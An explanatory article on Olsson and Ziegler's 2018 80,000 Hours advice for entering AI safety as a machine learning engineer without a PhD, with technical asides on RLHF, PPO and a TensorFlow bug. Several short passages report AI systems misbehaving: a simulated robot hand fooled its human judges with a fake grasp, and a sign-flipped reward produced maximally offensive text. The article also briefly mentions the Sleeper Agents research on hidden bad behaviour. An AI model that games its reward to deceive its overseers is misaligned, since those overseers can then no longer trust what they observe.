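# Catherine Olsson and Daniel Ziegler's 2018 advice on becoming a machine learning engineer in AI safety

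## Who were Olsson and Ziegler, and why did they say a PhD was not needed?

In November 2018 two machine learning engineers, Catherine Olsson and Daniel Ziegler, explained how a good programmer could get a job in AI safety without first finishing a PhD. AI safety work aims to make AI systems do what people intend and avoid serious harm. Olsson was then at Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, and Ziegler was at OpenAI, a research lab. Both had left PhD programs without finishing.

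Olsson and Ziegler published their advice through 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives free advice to people who want their careers to do a lot of good. Two Oxford students started it in 2011 and named it after the rough number of hours in a working life (40 years of 50 weeks of 40 hours). Powerful AI has topped its ranking of world problems since 2016. The main advice is in a long interview, Wiblin and Harris's *PhD or programming?* (2018), released on 2 November as episode 47 of the organisation's podcast. Robert Wiblin asked the questions and Keiran Harris produced the show. Olsson also wrote a step-by-step companion, 80,000 Hours' *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness* (2018).

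Eight months earlier, in March, regular listeners had heard quite different advice in *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), which set out the path of a research scientist at DeepMind, Alphabet's AI lab in London. Leike's plan was a degree in computer science and mathematics, at least one published paper, a PhD under a supervisor with plenty of time, and the top conferences along the way. That plan takes most of a decade, whereas Ziegler had prepared for his OpenAI interview in six weeks.

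### What the work was

In machine learning, a programmer supplies data and a training procedure instead of writing out the rules a system follows. The procedure adjusts the system's internal numbers until its outputs fit the data. Olsson told Wiblin the problem is that what a system learns "is not exactly what we wish it would have learned."

Ziegler's team worked mostly with deep reinforcement learning (deep RL), which trains a neural network by trial and error. The network controls an agent, such as a character in a video game, and after each action the network receives a number called the reward. Training makes actions that lead to more reward more likely. In a game the reward can be the score, but for most of what people want from a machine, no one knows how to write a formula for the reward.

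The team addressed this by learning the reward from people's judgements, which Ziegler explained using the example of a backflip. The experiment comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), a joint project of OpenAI and DeepMind. The agent was a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper, which began by moving at random. A person watched two clips of it, each a second or two long, and picked the one that looked more like a backflip. A second neural network, the reward model, learned to predict those choices. The agent then trained on the reward model's scores while the person kept judging new clips.

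The link between scores and choices is a short formula. If the reward model gives the two clips total scores of $R_1$ and $R_2$, the predicted chance that the person prefers the first is

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point about 73%, and a lead of two about 88%. Training shifts the scores until these predictions match the recorded choices as well as they can. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, Hopper could flip, land upright and do it again. In OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the researchers reported spending two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, with a much less elegant result. But when researchers used this method to teach a simulated robot to grasp objects, it learned to hold its hand in front of the object instead, which looked like a grasp from the camera's angle and fooled the human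 judges.

Olsson worked on adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker designs to make a system err. In the classic case, the attacker changes every pixel of a picture so slightly that a person sees no difference, but the classifier gives the wrong label. Seven weeks before the episode, *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* (Brown and Olsson, 2018) announced a contest with looser rules. Defenders would submit a program that tells birds from bicycles. Attackers could send in any unambiguous picture of either, and one confident mistake would break the defence. Every known technique struggled with this task, which people find trivial. Olsson told Wiblin that the pixel version was a toy problem and that a real system was very unlikely to fail that way. It was useful as evidence that classifiers had not learned the concepts people assumed they had.

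The two jobs had little in common beyond the tools, and both were very different from the decision theory that some researchers worked on at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that approached AI safety through mathematics. Olsson emphasized these differences, describing "AI safety" as the name of a community of people who liked the phrase, not of a single field. So whether someone needed a PhD depended on which kind of work they wanted to do.

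### Two ways out of a PhD

Olsson double-majored at MIT in computer science and in brain and cognitive sciences, then began a PhD in computational neuroscience at New York University. She found the work solitary and the feedback slow, and she wasn't trying to bring about any particular result in the world. After three years she left with a master's degree. She expected to end up doing data science for a company she didn't care about. But in spring 2016 she wrote to Greg Brockman of OpenAI, whom she knew slightly from MIT, to ask whether he had any jobs.

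As a trial, OpenAI had her spend her afternoons and evenings building a programming interface for one of its tools. This was probably the interface that let people working in languages such as Java and C++ use OpenAI Gym, a collection of practice environments for reinforcement learning. Brockman and his colleague Jie Tang credited that interface to her in OpenAI's *Team update August*. The trial went well and she joined as a software engineer. Her first project there, Universe, was meant to turn any computer game into a training environment. Researchers never took it up, which she attributed to the games running only in real time and the uncertain quality of the training signal. She then built the system that measured progress on OpenAI's agent for the game Dota 2. An agent that plays against itself always ties, so she had older and newer versions play each other and tracked how the win rate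 changed. By the time of the interview she was a research software engineer on Ian Goodfellow's team at Google Brain.

Ziegler also studied computer science at MIT. According to *Daniel Ziegler*, his staff page at METR (an AI evaluation group where he later worked), he spent his undergraduate and master's years on formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. *Using Crash Hoare Logic for Certifying the FSCQ File System* (Chen, Ziegler and colleagues, 2015), on which he is second author, presents a file system with a computer-checked proof that no sequence of crashes and reboots would make it lose data. The paper won a best paper award at a leading conference on operating systems, so this work was strong research, though not in machine learning.

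Stanford admitted him to a machine learning PhD anyway, but he went on leave after two weeks. He realized he had a lot of catching up to do and, more importantly to him, he had no safety research ideas of his own that he thought would make much difference. He took a couple of months to think, helped a little on a project at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, and applied to OpenAI and MIRI, which both made him offers. In May 2018 he became the first research engineer on OpenAI's safety team.

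### Why safety teams wanted engineers

Roughly, a research scientist chooses the questions and leads the projects, while a research engineer builds, runs and debugs the experiments, often starting from someone else's idea. Both guests thought the titles were a poor guide to the work people did. Ziegler estimated that "maybe 75%" of a machine learning researcher's work was the same as an engineer's, such as writing, running, tuning and debugging models. Researchers spent the rest of their time keeping up with the literature and thinking of new directions.

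That figure is an offhand guess from someone about four months into the job, and it describes one team in a very empirical field. But the backflip paper makes it easy to believe. Its central idea fits in a sentence, but to test it, Christiano and colleagues needed a way to show clips to contractors and store their answers, three processes running at the same time, and trials on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games. Then they removed pieces and ran it again to see which ones mattered. In one variant, they collected all the human judgements at the start of training. On Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to score, so the same volley went on and on, which is the sort of problem people find by building the system and watching it.

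In autumn 2018 the OpenAI safety team had about six people. Ziegler told Wiblin that he had taken over implementation from Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Irving, which gave them more time to think about the overall design of their methods. He believed that without him the team would have been short an engineer for at least the next half year or so. Safety projects there had usually occupied one researcher, perhaps one and a half, but a new effort to apply human feedback to natural language had about four. The team had also just opened a position for a general software engineer to do things like build a website for collecting human data and make experiments run faster, and it required no machine learning experience.

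Other groups were hiring too. In her guide for 80,000 Hours, Olsson listed two more employers that did not ask for machine learning experience: MIRI, and Ought, which ran experiments on splitting hard questions into small ones that different people could answer separately. DeepMind, Google and the Berkeley centre did ask for it, and so did OpenAI for its machine learning engineers, who had to write TensorFlow code in the interview. (TensorFlow is Google's software library for building neural networks.)

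Late in the conversation Olsson offered something she thought more useful than job titles, four kinds of skill:

1. Ordinary software engineering, such as building training environments, a pipeline for human feedback, or a dashboard where researchers can follow their experiments.
2. Machine learning implementation, which means turning an idea for an algorithm into working code and finding out why the code doesn't give the results it should.
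3. Research direction, or choosing which problem to take up next and which approach looks promising.
4. Machine learning theory, for instance proving a limit on how well any system could learn from data of a certain kind.

Research engineers mostly implement machine learning, but they also do some ordinary software work and some choosing of research directions. Research scientists tend to be stronger at choosing directions and at theory. Speeding up a deep RL system may need no theory, while proving an impossibility result about adversarial examples needs a great deal.

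Olsson also explained where engineers would not help. She borrowed the word "paradigm" from Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, for a set of questions and tools that a research community agrees will yield progress. Adversarial examples had a paradigm, which gave competent engineers what she called "a crank to turn". Other safety questions had no paradigm, so no number of programmers would settle them, and she doubted that humanity had any reliable way of producing a first one. The claim that a PhD was unnecessary therefore covers only people who can build things, in the parts of the field where somebody has already worked out what to build.

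### When a PhD is worth it

The obvious drawback of a PhD was the time it took, which Wiblin estimated at four to seven years for the one Ziegler gave up. But both guests talked more about the need for a purpose. Olsson compared a doctoral programme to a hackerspace, a workshop with shared tools, where people who come with a project get a lot done and people who wander in and start plugging things together do not. She advised against going straight from an undergraduate degree, where teachers set every task, into a programme where nobody does. An engineering job avoided this problem because Ziegler did not have to invent a research approach. He had to judge which group's approach was the most promising, and he settled on OpenAI's.

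When asked, both said they were learning more at work than they would have on a PhD. Olsson's answer is stronger evidence because she had three years to compare, while Ziegler had only two weeks.

Both thought a PhD made sense for some people. Olsson recommended one to people who need long, close work with a mentor who has very sharp research judgement. For those who need only a year of that, she suggested a residency or fellowship at a lab. Ziegler would have gone back to a PhD if he had his own research question and thought academia was the right place to pursue it. He felt much better prepared for one after working as an engineer than when he had started his. The PhD did not have to be in safety. Christiano did his in theoretical computer science, and Ziegler concluded that it is hard to learn how to do research and how to do safety research at the same time, because safety research has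 so few settled methods.

Olsson and Ziegler therefore disagreed with Leike less than the two episodes suggest. Leike told Wiblin and Harris that he recommended a machine learning PhD because that was where the field was shortest of people, and he said DeepMind's safety team would gladly hire those with a doctorate "or equivalent experience". He was describing how to become a research scientist, while Olsson and Ziegler were mostly describing how to become a machine learning engineer.

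The AI safety researcher Adam Gleave objected more sharply in *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* (2024). He argued that the field was short of research leads, people who can develop and evaluate new ideas, and that engineering jobs and independent research are usually much worse training for that role than a doctorate. Olsson's own case gives the argument some support. More than two years after leaving NYU, she still did not count choosing a research direction and leading it alone among her skills, though she was working on it. So although skipping a PhD gets people onto a team sooner, it may delay those who want to lead research.

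*You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* points out that starting a PhD does not commit a student to six years, because a student who finds something better can leave, at the risk of upsetting an advisor. Olsson and Ziegler had both left PhDs, she at NYU and he at Stanford. NYU was less generous with leave, and Olsson did a third year there before leaving.

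## What did they tell people to study, and how did Ziegler prepare?

In her guide for 80,000 Hours, Olsson described how programmers without a PhD could teach themselves machine learning in a few months. She used Ziegler's preparation for OpenAI as a case study.

### The steps in the guide

Olsson began by saying that applicants needed a bachelor's degree in computer science or another technical field, or comparable experience. They also needed an interest in AI safety and, usually, a willingness to move to London or the San Francisco Bay Area. They had to be software engineers strong enough to pass a Google software engineering interview. The "few months" begin only after someone meets that demanding standard. Anyone who met it could apply right away to the teams that wanted general software engineers. The rest of the guide was for people who wanted to build and debug machine learning systems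 and had never done it.

Next, they should find out whether they would like the work. Olsson pointed readers to two blog posts that make it sound unpleasant. In *Why is machine learning 'hard'?*, S. Zayd Enam argued that the difficulty is mostly debugging and often has little to do with mathematics. An ordinary program can fail because of its algorithm or its code. A machine learning program can also fail because of its data, or because the model is too limited for the task. If each of these can go wrong in ten ways, the programmer has 100 combinations to search in an ordinary program and 10,000 in a machine learning program. Each attempted fix can also take hours or days to test, because the network has to train again.

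The other post, Matthew Rahtz's *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (2018), describes his attempt to reimplement Christiano and colleagues' system from the backflip paper as a side project. He allowed three months, which he thought was pessimistic, and took about eight. Getting the code to work on a supposedly simple environment took four times as long as writing it. One fault, in how the program rescaled rewards and pixel values, delayed him by a couple of months. He spent about $850 on rented computers, partly because he had to repeat runs after settings that had worked once turned out to succeed only one time in three. At the end he thought he had become a better engineer but not a much better researcher, though he had wanted to improve at research. That gives some support to Gleave's view that engineering is poor training for leading research.

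The two guests differed a little on how quickly a person could find out whether the work suited them. Ziegler told Wiblin and Harris that a person could tell whether the work was bearable by spending a couple of days trying to replicate a paper. Olsson remembered an OpenAI engineer who had needed a month to debug one algorithm, and she didn't think people would learn much from a weekend here and there. Both can be right, because two days may be enough to learn whether unexplained failures make a person miserable, but having nothing working by then doesn't show that they lack the ability.

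Olsson recommended that complete beginners spend a few hours a week on an online course, either fast.ai's Practical Deep Learning for Coders or Google's Machine Learning Crash Course. People with jobs could look for training inside their company, or ask a manager for a fifth of their time to try machine learning on a company project. In the interview she favoured fast.ai for working programmers, because it gets them running code early and shows them how to proceed in small steps. Beginners who go straight to reimplementing a paper often get confused, because they can't tell where to start or whether they are making progress.

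The next and main part was at least 200 hours of focused work implementing and debugging known algorithms, which is five weeks full-time or about three months at 15 hours a week. Olsson based the figure on the experience of others who had taken this path, and expected people with less background to need more. She told readers to pick a subfield that mattered to a lab they liked, such as deep RL, defences against adversarial examples, interpretability (working out what goes on inside a network) or verification (proving that a network will stay within set limits). She advised them to read a few dozen of its key papers and write their own versions of a few algorithms that the other papers build on. They did not have to keep up with the latest papers, invent anything or work on safety yet. Established algorithms were probably better to learn from, and they have published scores, so a learner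 can tell when the code is wrong.

One listener followed this advice in 2020 and described the experience in *Reinforcement Learning with OpenAI's Spinning Up*. The listener studied for about 360 hours over six months and spent the first three months on prerequisites. That leaves roughly 180 hours for the algorithms, close to Olsson's minimum. The listener was pleased with the result but still felt very much a beginner.

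Olsson wanted people to email the team they hoped to join before they put in those hours. If they described exactly what they planned to study, a manager could tell them which parts the job didn't require. The last step was to apply. Applicants to a large company should check that somebody there worked on the research areas they wanted, then name those areas. Those who couldn't get a safety job could take a related one and move into safety later, or try a one-year residency at a company such as Google, Facebook or Microsoft.

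She also told listeners not to limit themselves to teams with "safety" in the name. Google's AI division had no such team, but people there worked on robustness, interpretability and learning from human feedback. She suggested starting from a question and finding out who was working on it, whatever they called it. She thought verification was one overlooked area. Olsson acknowledged that people can convince themselves almost any job is relevant. She warned that it is easy to do work that only "rhymes with" the problem one cares about, though such a job could still provide useful experience.

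### Learning to do a task

Olsson's main principle was "Rather than learn X, try to learn to do X." For example, someone might try to get DQN, a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm, to play Atari games. They can see whether it plays, whereas they would have no way to know when they had finished learning reinforcement learning.

She credited *Dive in*, an essay by Nate Soares of MIRI, for the general attitude. Soares imagined two students who want to change the world. Alice has a hopeless plan that ends with her as president of the United Nations. Bob sees that it is hopeless and waits for a better one. Soares would bet on Alice, because she will keep running into facts that force her to revise her plan, and Bob won't. He admitted that most of his own attempts to leap into things had failed, and that people would need a lot of luck. The essay is an argument for starting early, but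 it gives little evidence of how often that works.

Olsson's version is safer because she told listeners to write down a concrete plan and show it to someone who already had the job. Newcomers tend to think they must first read twelve books or master several fields, and an insider might tell them that half or two thirds of that is unnecessary. The people she most often saw fail wanted to get good at machine learning in general, read a great deal and ended up prepared for no particular job. She didn't object to reading for context, as long as people didn't confuse it with preparing for an interview.

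Ziegler described his approach as depth-first. He went straight to deep RL algorithms, as nearly his first serious machine learning project, and learned statistics or linear algebra when he needed them. The mathematics he used day to day at OpenAI was limited to basic probability (including expected value, variance and bias), a good understanding of linear algebra, and enough calculus to take gradients. A gradient is a list of numbers showing how much a result would change if each input changed slightly, and it is used in training to determine how to adjust the network. Olsson thought knowing what a gradient is was far more important than being able to calculate one, since TensorFlow does the calculating. A person who understands gradients will think of measuring one when a network stops learning.

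She also liked to go through other people's code line by line, asking why the programmer had made each choice. This worked better for her than reading papers, which often leave out tricks that their results depend on, such as how the data was rescaled. When she couldn't explain a line, she knew what to look up to understand that algorithm.

### Ziegler's six weeks

In January 2018 Ziegler asked Dario Amodei, who led OpenAI's safety team, how to prepare. Amodei sent him a list of key deep RL papers compiled by Joshua Achiam, a researcher on the team, and told him to read them all and implement some. Not everyone could get such advice from the head of the team, and Ziegler said he had been lucky. He then studied full time for about six weeks with a housemate.

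The list had about fifty papers when Ziegler used it, and the public version, OpenAI's *Key Papers in Deep RL*, now has 105. He and his housemate read 20 to 30 of them. They spent perhaps an hour and a half reading each paper separately and half an hour discussing it, or 40 to 60 hours in total. Six ordinary working weeks come to 240 hours, and in some weeks they worked 12 hours a day, so reading and discussing papers took at most about a quarter of their time. They spent the rest writing and debugging deep RL code, apart from a little revision and some practice with images and text.

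They wrote two families of algorithm in TensorFlow. The first was Q-learning, starting with DQN (deep Q-network). The network estimates $Q(s,a)$, the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in situation $s$. The agent mostly picks the action with the highest estimate. Training then pulls the estimate towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

where $r$ is the reward the agent has just received, $s'$ is the situation it is now in, and $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. They also built two extensions. Double DQN deals with a bias in this formula: the estimates are noisy, and taking the highest tends to select one that is too high. Prioritized replay trains more often on past steps where the network's estimate was furthest off.

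The second family, policy gradients, adjusts the agent's behaviour more directly. Typically, actions that turn out better than expected become more likely. Ziegler and his housemate implemented three of these:

- A2C, which also trains an estimate of how well the agent should expect to do, as a standard for judging its actions.
- PPO, which discourages any single update from changing the agent's behaviour too much.
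- DDPG, which handles actions that are continuous quantities, such as the force on a robot's joint.

Each algorithm took between two and ten days, with the basics usually working after two, and they worked on one while experiments for another were running. They did a lot of pair programming and kept very different hours, so between them they probably spent 16 hours a day coding or debugging. They tried hardest to perfect PPO, and came close to matching the performance of OpenAI Baselines, the lab's published implementations, which they used as the standard.

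They tested every algorithm on easy environments before moving to harder ones. Cartpole, in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, was among the simplest, and Atari games such as Breakout were among the hardest. How easy an environment was depended on the algorithm. Cartpole, for example, has a long time horizon, which makes it difficult for some algorithms. When a program half worked, they reread the code and checked measurements from the training run for signs of a bug, instead of just adjusting the settings.

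Achiam (2018), in *Spinning Up as a Deep RL Researcher*, recommended much the same routine. He told beginners to write the simplest algorithms first and to debug them on toy problems where a test takes less than five minutes. If the agent didn't learn, they should assume there was a bug. He warned that broken RL code "almost always fails silently", meaning that the program appears to run fine but the agent never learns the task.

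### A week on one bug

Ziegler and his housemate lost a week to a failure of this kind in PPO. A PPO agent chooses its actions at random, according to probabilities that the network sets. Early in training it needs to keep trying different things, so programmers often add an entropy bonus, an extra reward for keeping its choices varied. For probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, the entropy is

$$H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

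Entropy is highest when all actions are equally likely, and zero when the agent always does the same thing. Their agent's entropy kept collapsing. They isolated different parts of the program, went through their measurements, and eventually turned the entropy bonus all the way up. That had no effect, so they knew the problem was in the bonus itself.

The cause was a TensorFlow function called softmax_cross_entropy_with_logits, which passed no gradient back through one of its inputs. Ziegler didn't give the line of code, so the details here are a reconstruction from his description. The network produces a raw score $z_i$, called a logit, for each action. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. The TensorFlow function takes the scores and a second set of probabilities $q$, called labels, and computes the cross-entropy between them:

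$$H(q, p) = -\sum_i q_i \log p_i$$

If $q$ equals $p$, this is exactly the entropy. To compute the entropy, a programmer can pass in the agent's own probabilities as the labels, and the function will return the right number.

But it will give the wrong gradient. The function is meant for classification, where the labels are the correct answers and training has no business changing them. According to TensorFlow's *tf.nn.softmax_cross_entropy_with_logits*, gradients flow only into the logits, so the function treats the labels as constants. The gradient for each score is then

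$$\frac{\partial H(q,p)}{\partial z_i} = \text{softmax}(z)_i - q_i = p_i - q_i$$

The test code that Google published for the function uses the same formula. When $q$ equals $p$, the result is zero for every action.

Suppose the agent has two actions, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. The correct gradient of the entropy is $-p_i(\log p_i + H(p))$, which is about −0.2 for the first score and +0.2 for the second. The bonus should therefore lower the first score and raise the second, making the probabilities more even. The faulty version gives 0.9 − 0.9 and 0.1 − 0.1, which are both zero, so even making the bonus a thousand times larger has no effect.

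Ziegler recalled that the next version of TensorFlow had already fixed the problem while they were coding. The replacement function, *softmax_cross_entropy_with_logits_v2*, sends gradients into both inputs. The bug illustrates Olsson's point about mathematics. Finding it took no difficult calculus, but a programmer who didn't know what a gradient was for would have had little reason to suspect a function that returned the correct value.

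### Details missing from the papers

Even without that bug, their PPO program scored well below Baselines on Atari games. They compared the two and found that much of the difference came from how Baselines prepared the images. It converted them to greyscale and combined two frames by keeping the brighter value of each pixel, which helps because some Atari games draw certain objects only on alternate frames. It did this once every four frames and gave the network the last four results together so it could detect movement. Ziegler said these details made a bigger difference than fixing bugs in their code.

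Roderick, MacGlashan and Tellex (2017) ran into the same difficulty while reproducing DQN's results, and noted in *Implementing the Deep Q-Network* that scientific publications can't always include every important setting and engineering solution. A beginner working from a paper alone can therefore fail without having misunderstood it, which is why both guests recommended looking at good code. Achiam agreed, but warned learners not to copy everything, because programmers often design libraries so that many algorithms can share code, and a person writing only one doesn't need that.

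On 8 November 2018, six days after the interview came out, OpenAI released *Spinning Up in Deep RL*, a package by Achiam that made this easier. OpenAI created it partly because people kept asking how to get started in AI safety. It included the paper list, Achiam's essay, an introduction to the theory, exercises, and short, separate implementations that a learner could compare with the mathematics. The announcement listed six algorithms, including PPO and DDPG but not DQN. Ziegler taught DQN at a workshop the following February, leading participants through an implementation step by step. More than 500 people applied and about 90 attended, according to OpenAI's *Spinning Up in Deep RL* (2019).

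Ziegler had prepared without the package. After six weeks he could discuss the trade-offs between RL algorithms fluently and turn the mathematics in a paper into running code. He thought another subfield would probably have worked just as well, because what mattered was learning TensorFlow and the routine of implementing an idea. But he told Wiblin and Harris that his knowledge was still "pretty shaky", and that he had got through his interviews despite many gaps in the basics. He wished he had spent a little more time on the underlying concepts and mathematics. A learner who works depth-first, going back to the fundamentals only when stuck, will miss the ones that haven't caused trouble yet.

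## Could other people repeat what Ziegler did?

On the episode's web page, Wiblin and Harris compared Ziegler's six weeks of preparation with a PhD that might have taken six years, and said both guests expected that others could do what he did. But the six weeks covered only interview preparation, by someone Stanford had already admitted to a machine learning PhD. The six years would have covered a whole degree, including research, and Ziegler had hoped to do useful safety work as a PhD student. A new PhD graduate who wanted the OpenAI job would also still have had to prepare for the interview.

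Comparing calendar time is fairer. Ziegler asked Amodei for advice in January 2018 and started work in May, so the move took about four months, plus the time he had already taken off to think. That is much faster than a PhD for someone who wants to start useful work soon, but less impressive for someone who wants to lead research. According to METR, he spent three years at OpenAI and two at Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety group, before he joined METR and led its research on agents. Those roughly five years are about as long as the degree he gave up would have taken. He lost little by taking this route, though, because he earned a salary throughout and was first author of an influential paper in his second year.

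### What Ziegler started with

Ziegler had been programming for years and had helped write a prize-winning paper, though in another field. He told Wiblin and Harris that a strong computer science background and some research experience were good signs, but not strictly necessary. He also knew people at OpenAI and called their advice on what to study "definitely essential". He had a housemate who would work on the same code for 12 hours a day. He could also afford a couple of months without a job, which he described as a very privileged position.

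Some of this is easy to copy. The paper list is public, anyone can email a team, and it's possible to find a study partner. Money is harder to find. Wiblin suggested applying to a fund called Effective Altruism Grants whenever it next opened. Olsson thought lack of free time stopped more engineers than the difficulty of the subject did. Nobody can make up Ziegler's years of earlier training in six weeks.

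Both guests also talked about luck. Olsson pointed out that if she had left graduate school in a different year, OpenAI would not have been hiring people like her. Ziegler agreed, and chance had played a part in his own story. Just as he started at Stanford, he uploaded his raw genetic data to an online service, which wrongly told him that he had a rare heart condition. The false alarm helped push him into taking leave. Olsson wanted struggling listeners to remember the role of luck, because they might have the skills but not have had the opening yet.

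### How many engineers could do it?

Wiblin asked what fraction of software developers could move into jobs like theirs. Olsson said she would "go out on a limb and say most". When he asked Ziegler whether others could do it as quickly as he had, Ziegler said he didn't think many people had tried, and he expected it to take most people somewhat longer.

Olsson's guess is more believable as a claim about learning than about getting hired. In her own guide, she asks for engineers who could pass a Google interview, a much smaller group than most developers. There were also very few jobs. A second research engineer had joined Ziegler on the OpenAI safety team two weeks before the recording, and a third was due the following week. He said the team might raise its standards if it managed to hire fast enough, which would make his path harder as more people followed it.

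Wiblin raised a problem with learning from two people who succeeded, saying, "You don't want to select based on the Y axis". Suppose 100 engineers each spend six weeks on deep RL and five get jobs. An interview with one of the five would be just as encouraging as if 80 had got jobs, so a listener can't judge the odds without knowing what happened to the others.

It didn't work out for everyone mentioned in the episode. Ziegler said that a couple of smart people, good software engineers, had done trials on the OpenAI safety team, found machine learning too much of a pain, and decided not to continue. One of them went to work at MIRI. They seem to have left because they disliked the work, which a coding test or a degree would not have predicted.

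Ziegler was unsure he could make the move until the offers arrived, so low confidence was a poor warning sign in his case. Olsson thought a better sign was how fast someone could try something, see the result and change it. Her example was Tom Brown, her co-author on the bird-and-bicycle contest, who had built web products at startups before he became one of the most successful research engineers she knew.

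### Evidence from other people

Greg Brockman, the OpenAI co-founder who had given Olsson her trial, made a similar move and took longer. In *How I became a machine learning practitioner*, he describes trying in July 2017 to train a Dota 2 agent to imitate recorded human play. He kept losing track of which code had produced which result and finding small bugs that had corrupted his experiments. A colleague used his program as a starting point for one manoeuvre, then found a better method that didn't use it. Brockman did no more machine learning on that project.

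Brockman tried again in November 2018, the month the episode came out. He spent three months teaching himself from the course OpenAI had written for its Fellows programme, aiming to build a chatbot. His breakthrough came when the chatbot got so slow that he rewrote part of someone else's language model to speed it up. He threw away several attempts, and by the time one worked he understood the whole model. He then started a real project, advised by two of OpenAI's leading researchers. Nine months after he began, he felt he was becoming competent but had not mastered the subject.

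That is a higher standard than passing an interview, so the nine months and the six weeks can't fairly be compared. But Brockman was an exceptional programmer who had worked at OpenAI for three years, and he didn't need anyone to hire him. He concluded that most good programmers could do it if they knew or were willing to learn the mathematics, and said his biggest obstacle had been his reluctance to be a beginner again. He had also seen engineers in the Fellows and Scholars programmes retrain in a few months. OpenAI had selected those engineers, though, and his post ends by inviting readers to apply for jobs there.

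Ryan Carey, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute who sometimes coached people for 80,000 Hours, gave a more specific estimate. Lynette Bye (2019) summarised his advice in *Ryan Carey on how to transition from being a software engineer*. Carey thought the bar for safety engineers was high, "but not insanely so". In his view, someone with a couple of years at Google and an interest in AI had a fair chance of a research engineering job at a top company lab. Someone with a couple of years at a less prestigious firm had a fair chance at a top academic lab. Those who missed out could find ordinary machine learning jobs. He told people not to quit their jobs unless they could easily get another.

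Carey gave no numbers for "a fair chance", but he had talked to many people who wanted to make the move. Bye also checked the advice with Ziegler, who agreed with it and suggested reading widely and roughly reimplementing several papers, as well as fully replicating one. So a year after the episode, Ziegler endorsed a version of the path that starts with a couple of years in industry.

People who described their own attempts also seem to have progressed more slowly than Ziegler. The listener who worked through OpenAI's Spinning Up package in 2020 still felt like a beginner after six months, and Rahtz needed eight months to reproduce a single paper. Even these accounts probably overrepresent success, since people who give up early rarely write about it.

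### What 80,000 Hours measured

80,000 Hours was best placed to find out how many listeners had followed the advice. It surveyed its readers every year, and Wiblin asked for responses at the start and end of the episode. In its review of 2018, 80,000 Hours (2019) rated the career changes it had influenced by how much extra good it expected from its own contribution. It rated 487 of that year's changes at 1, another 38 at 10, and ten at 100. A typical change rated 100 was someone taking a promising job in one of the paths it recommended most.

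There seems to be no public count of how many of these changes, or later ones, were due to the episode or the guide. In its longer notes to the review, 80,000 Hours reported that the guide had about 19,000 views in its first two months, to the end of 2018. In the same notes, 21 of 39 people with changes rated 10 in 2018 said the organisation's online research had mattered most to their decision, and 12 said its one-to-one advice had. The notes have no category for the podcast. Almost all of the most valuable changes involved some contact in person, so even a very persuasive episode was unlikely to be the only cause.

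The timing makes the episode's effect harder to measure. According to the notes, people typically reported a first change of plans about a year after joining the newsletter, and needed two more years on average to reach a rating of 100. Most of the episode's effect would therefore have appeared around 2021. In its November 2020 review, 80,000 Hours reported 11 net new changes in its top category, but again didn't report the episode's effect separately. It also thought it had produced fewer changes in 2018 and 2019 than in 2017.

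One career change described in the notes was a move into technical AI safety by a very different route from Ziegler's. Zac Kenton was doing a PhD in theoretical physics in 2016, then worked as a data scientist, got advice from 80,000 Hours on publishing in machine learning, and became a postdoctoral researcher at Oxford. In 2018 the organisation became more selective about whom it encouraged to go into technical AI research, and it recorded fewer moves into that area as a result. It also worried about demoralising readers who couldn't get into the careers it recommended.

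To settle the question, someone would have to sign people up before they started studying. They would record each person's experience and savings, then the hours they studied, the jobs they applied for and where they were after one year and three years, including everyone who stopped. They would also have to track similar engineers who did a PhD or took an ordinary machine learning job. Without that data, we can't tell from the 19,000 views whether hundreds of people made the move successfully or almost none did.

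### What Olsson and Ziegler did next

Olsson left research engineering about two months after the episode. She joined Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, in January 2019 to work on risks from advanced AI, according to *New Staff in Operations, Programs, and Research* (Levine, 2019). One of her first tasks was to interview applicants for a fellowship for PhD students. She was still making grants for technical research in July 2020, when her old school's magazine profiled her (Collins, 2020, *Catherine Olsson ’08*).

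She later returned to research at Anthropic, an AI company founded by Amodei and other former OpenAI staff. There she was first author of *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), a study of how language models use earlier text. An induction head is a small part of the network that finds an earlier appearance of the current word and predicts that the word that followed it then will follow it again. If a text has mentioned "Harriet Okafor", the next "Harriet" makes "Okafor" more likely. Olsson and her colleagues found that these heads form quite suddenly, early in training, just as models get much better at using earlier text. Their evidence that the heads caused this improvement was strong for small models but mostly correlational for large ones. Olsson reached this point without a doctorate, and in 2018 she had not counted leading research among her skills.

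Ziegler stayed at OpenAI until about 2021, working on human feedback and on the large language model GPT-3. At Redwood he trained systems on adversarial examples, which was close to Olsson's old subject. He has since left METR too. He also co-wrote *Sleeper Agents* (2024), an Anthropic-led paper on whether safety training can remove hidden bad behaviour from a model.

His best-known early work is *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the natural-language project he had mentioned to Wiblin. It applied the backflip method to GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI language model. This time people picked the best of four possible continuations of a text, and the researchers trained the language model with PPO, the algorithm Ziegler had worked hardest on in his six weeks. If $x$ is the text so far and $y$ a continuation, the model's reward was

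$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score, $\pi$ is the probability the model in training gives to $y$, $\rho$ is the probability the original model gave to $y$, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. The penalty keeps the model from drifting into strange text that happens to score well. About 5,000 human choices were enough to change the model's writing style. With 60,000 it learned to summarise, mostly by copying whole sentences. One night a bug reversed the sign of the reward, and while the researchers slept, the model learned to write the most offensive text it could.

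### Did learning from human feedback make AI safer?

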